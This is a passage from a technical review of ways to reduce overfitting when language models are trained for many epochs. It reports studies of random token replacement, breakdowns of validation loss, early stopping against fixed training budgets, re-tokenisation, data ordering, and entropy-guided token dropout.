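Replacement therefore shrinks every prediction towards the corpus average. Take a vocabulary of 100 equally common tokens, with replacements drawn evenly from all of them. Then π(c) and q(c) are both 0.01, and at a replacement rate of 15%, α is 0.85. If the true probability of some next token is 0.99, the model's best prediction during training is

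0.85 × 0.99 + 0.15 × 0.01 = 0.843

All the tokens are genuine at test time, so these less confident predictions raise the loss. If the other 99 tokens share the remaining probability equally, the average loss rises by 0.13. For a less predictable token, with a true probability of 0.2, the prediction falls to about 0.17 and the average loss rises by only 0.003. Replacement raises the loss most when text is highly predictable. The effect resembles that of Bishop's input noise, which also made outputs less sensitive to inputs.

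The shrinkage is weaker on real text. Shin and Kim's vocabulary has 64,000 tokens, many of which never occur in a given corpus. Such tokens made up about a third of the random replacements on Korean web text and nearly all of them on records of chess games. A model can learn to recognise these tokens as errors and remain confident about the genuine ones. The average weight on the corpus average after a genuine token was at most 0.06 on real text, compared with about 0.15 on the artificial text.

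### A smaller late rise without less memorisation

To find out where the benefit comes from, Shin and Kim split the final validation loss into four parts:

final loss = H + (A − H) + (M − A) + (final loss − M)

H is the entropy of the text, which is the lowest loss any model could reach. The researchers can calculate it exactly because they generated the text. A is the loss of the same model after training on plentiful data, and M is the lowest validation loss it reaches on the small dataset. The last part, the late rise, is how much the loss increases after its lowest point.

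They trained on 2 million tokens for about 65 epochs, with and without 15% replacement. The figures are averages over three seeds:

| Artificial text | Replacement | H | A − H | M − A | Late rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very predictable | None | 1.65 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 2.29 |
| Very predictable | 15% | 1.65 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 2.41 |
| Less predictable | None | 5.02 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 4.78 |
| Less predictable | 15% | 5.02 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 2.02 |
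| Nearly random | None | 6.81 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 5.39 |
| Nearly random | 15% | 6.81 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 2.05 |

On the two less predictable kinds of text, replacement cut the late rise by about 60%. It did not lower the minimum loss, because the small improvement in M − A only offset the increase in A − H. On the very predictable text, replacement raised the minimum loss and did not reduce the late rise. When data were plentiful, replacement did slight harm on all three kinds of text.

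Shin and Kim attribute the late rise to memorisation, but replacement did not make the models memorise less. They gave each trained model passages from its training data and checked whether it could reproduce the next 50 tokens exactly. On the less predictable text, the middle of the three kinds, replacement raised the share of exact reproductions from 55% to 79%. The share also rose on the other two kinds.

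The training and validation losses are consistent with this. In the middle case, the training loss was 0.30 with and without replacement, but replacement lowered the validation loss from 10.02 to 7.32. The generalisation gap therefore shrank from 9.72 to 7.02.

Shrinkage may explain how this is possible. A model that has memorised its training text can be confidently wrong about new text. If it gives the correct next token a probability of 0.0001, the loss is 9.2. Giving a corpus average of 0.01 a 15% weight in the prediction raises the probability only to about 0.0016, but lowers the loss to 6.4. This is only a rough explanation, because the formula describes an ideal model that has not memorised anything. However, Shin and Kim did find that replacement moved their models' predictions on new text closer to the corpus average.

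### Early stopping against a fixed budget

The value of replacement therefore depends on when training ends. Early stopping keeps the version of the model with the lowest validation loss, while training on a fixed budget continues for a set number of updates. Shin and Kim compared the two on ten real corpora, using a model with 336 million parameters. Most runs lasted about 22 epochs or more, far past the point of lowest validation loss.

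On Korean web text, 15% replacement reduced the late rise in loss by about 35% and the final loss by 0.93. The lowest loss fell only from 4.91 to 4.85, a change within the variation between seeds. On Japanese web text, the final loss fell by 1.14 and the lowest by 0.09. Replacement therefore helps a developer who keeps the version of the model with the lowest loss far less than one who keeps the final version.

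For a fairer test, Shin and Kim chose the number of epochs in advance and lowered the learning rate to match. They tried five budgets from two to eight epochs and took the best one for each method. Replacement lowered the loss by 0.16 on Korean text and 0.08 on Japanese, though the Korean figure varied considerably between seeds. With only two epochs, replacement raised the loss by 0.06 on both, because overfitting had not yet begun.

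The best replacement rate also depends on when training stops. On Korean text, replacing half of the tokens reduced the final loss the most, by 1.85, but raised the lowest loss reached during training by 0.10. Replacing 10% of the tokens reduced that lowest loss the most, by 0.09.

Early stopping can distort the comparison if it ends training too soon, because the validation loss sometimes rises for a while before falling to a new low. Shin and Kim checked 174 runs and found that stopping at the first evaluation without improvement would have missed the lowest loss in 79 of them, 58 of which used replacement. Waiting for five evaluations without improvement would have missed it in only two.

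Replacement lowered the average final loss on nine of the ten corpora, although the differences on two collections of database queries were within the noise. It raised the loss by 0.06 on the tenth, a set of census records. These records are so repetitive that the compression program gzip reduces them to about 5% of their size, a greater reduction than for any of 64 other collections of prose and code. The shrinkage account predicts harm on such predictable text. But nearly all the replacements in the census records were tokens that never occur there, so the formula implies very little shrinkage, no more than on two corpora that replacement helped. One harmed corpus is also too few to establish a threshold.

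It is unclear how well replacement would work in larger models with well-tuned weight decay. On Korean web text, it removed 53% of the late rise in a 134-million-parameter model but only 35% in the larger one. Xu and colleagues found that MIR, by contrast, helped larger models more. When Shin and Kim raised the weight decay from 0.1 to 0.5, replacement still removed 46% of the late rise on Korean text and 39% on computer code. Even 0.5 may be too weak, since the best value for Xu and colleagues' 257-million-parameter model was 1.6, though they trained on much more text.

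### Re-tokenisation, data order and selective masking

Another way to vary repeated text is to change how the tokeniser splits it into tokens. A tokeniser normally divides a word the same way every time. With random re-tokenisation, "unhappy" might be a single token in one epoch and "un" plus "happy" in the next, so the input changes but the text stays correct.

Chai and Xiong tested random re-tokenisation on models with 45 million parameters. They measured the loss in bits per byte, which allows a fair comparison between different ways of splitting the same text. Re-tokenisation raised the loss by 0.021 in runs of one epoch and 0.010 in runs of four, but lowered it by 0.022 in runs of eight and 0.154 in runs of sixteen. Switching it off for the last fifth of training helped in runs of up to four epochs but hurt in runs of sixteen. The models had no weight decay or dropout, which probably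 made the benefit of re-tokenisation larger.

They also changed the order of the data without changing how often each token appeared. Shuffling large blocks of text every epoch, rather than keeping a fixed order, changed the loss by less than 0.01. Geiping and colleagues similarly found that reshuffling batches made little difference to image networks. However, repeating each block many times in a row before moving to the next raised the loss by up to 0.46. It also nearly eliminated the difference between the loss on new text and on text already used in training, so the models with the smallest gap performed worst.

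Masking can also target particular tokens. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout*, continued training existing language models on a small collection of mathematical text. Over many repeats, the validation loss on easily predicted tokens stayed near zero, while the loss on hard ones fell and then rose. Their method therefore masks only tokens from the more predictable half of each text, where the model has little left to learn. It starts with almost no masking and increases the rate around the point where ordinary training begins to overfit.

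On models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, this method gave better results in mathematics and programming than ordinary dropout, weight decay or noise added to the inputs. The rising masking rate avoided the slow early learning that a constant rate caused. The schedule resembles the one that worked best for the larger vision transformer, where stochastic depth was off at first and then on. However, developers need a trial run without masking to find out when overfitting begins.
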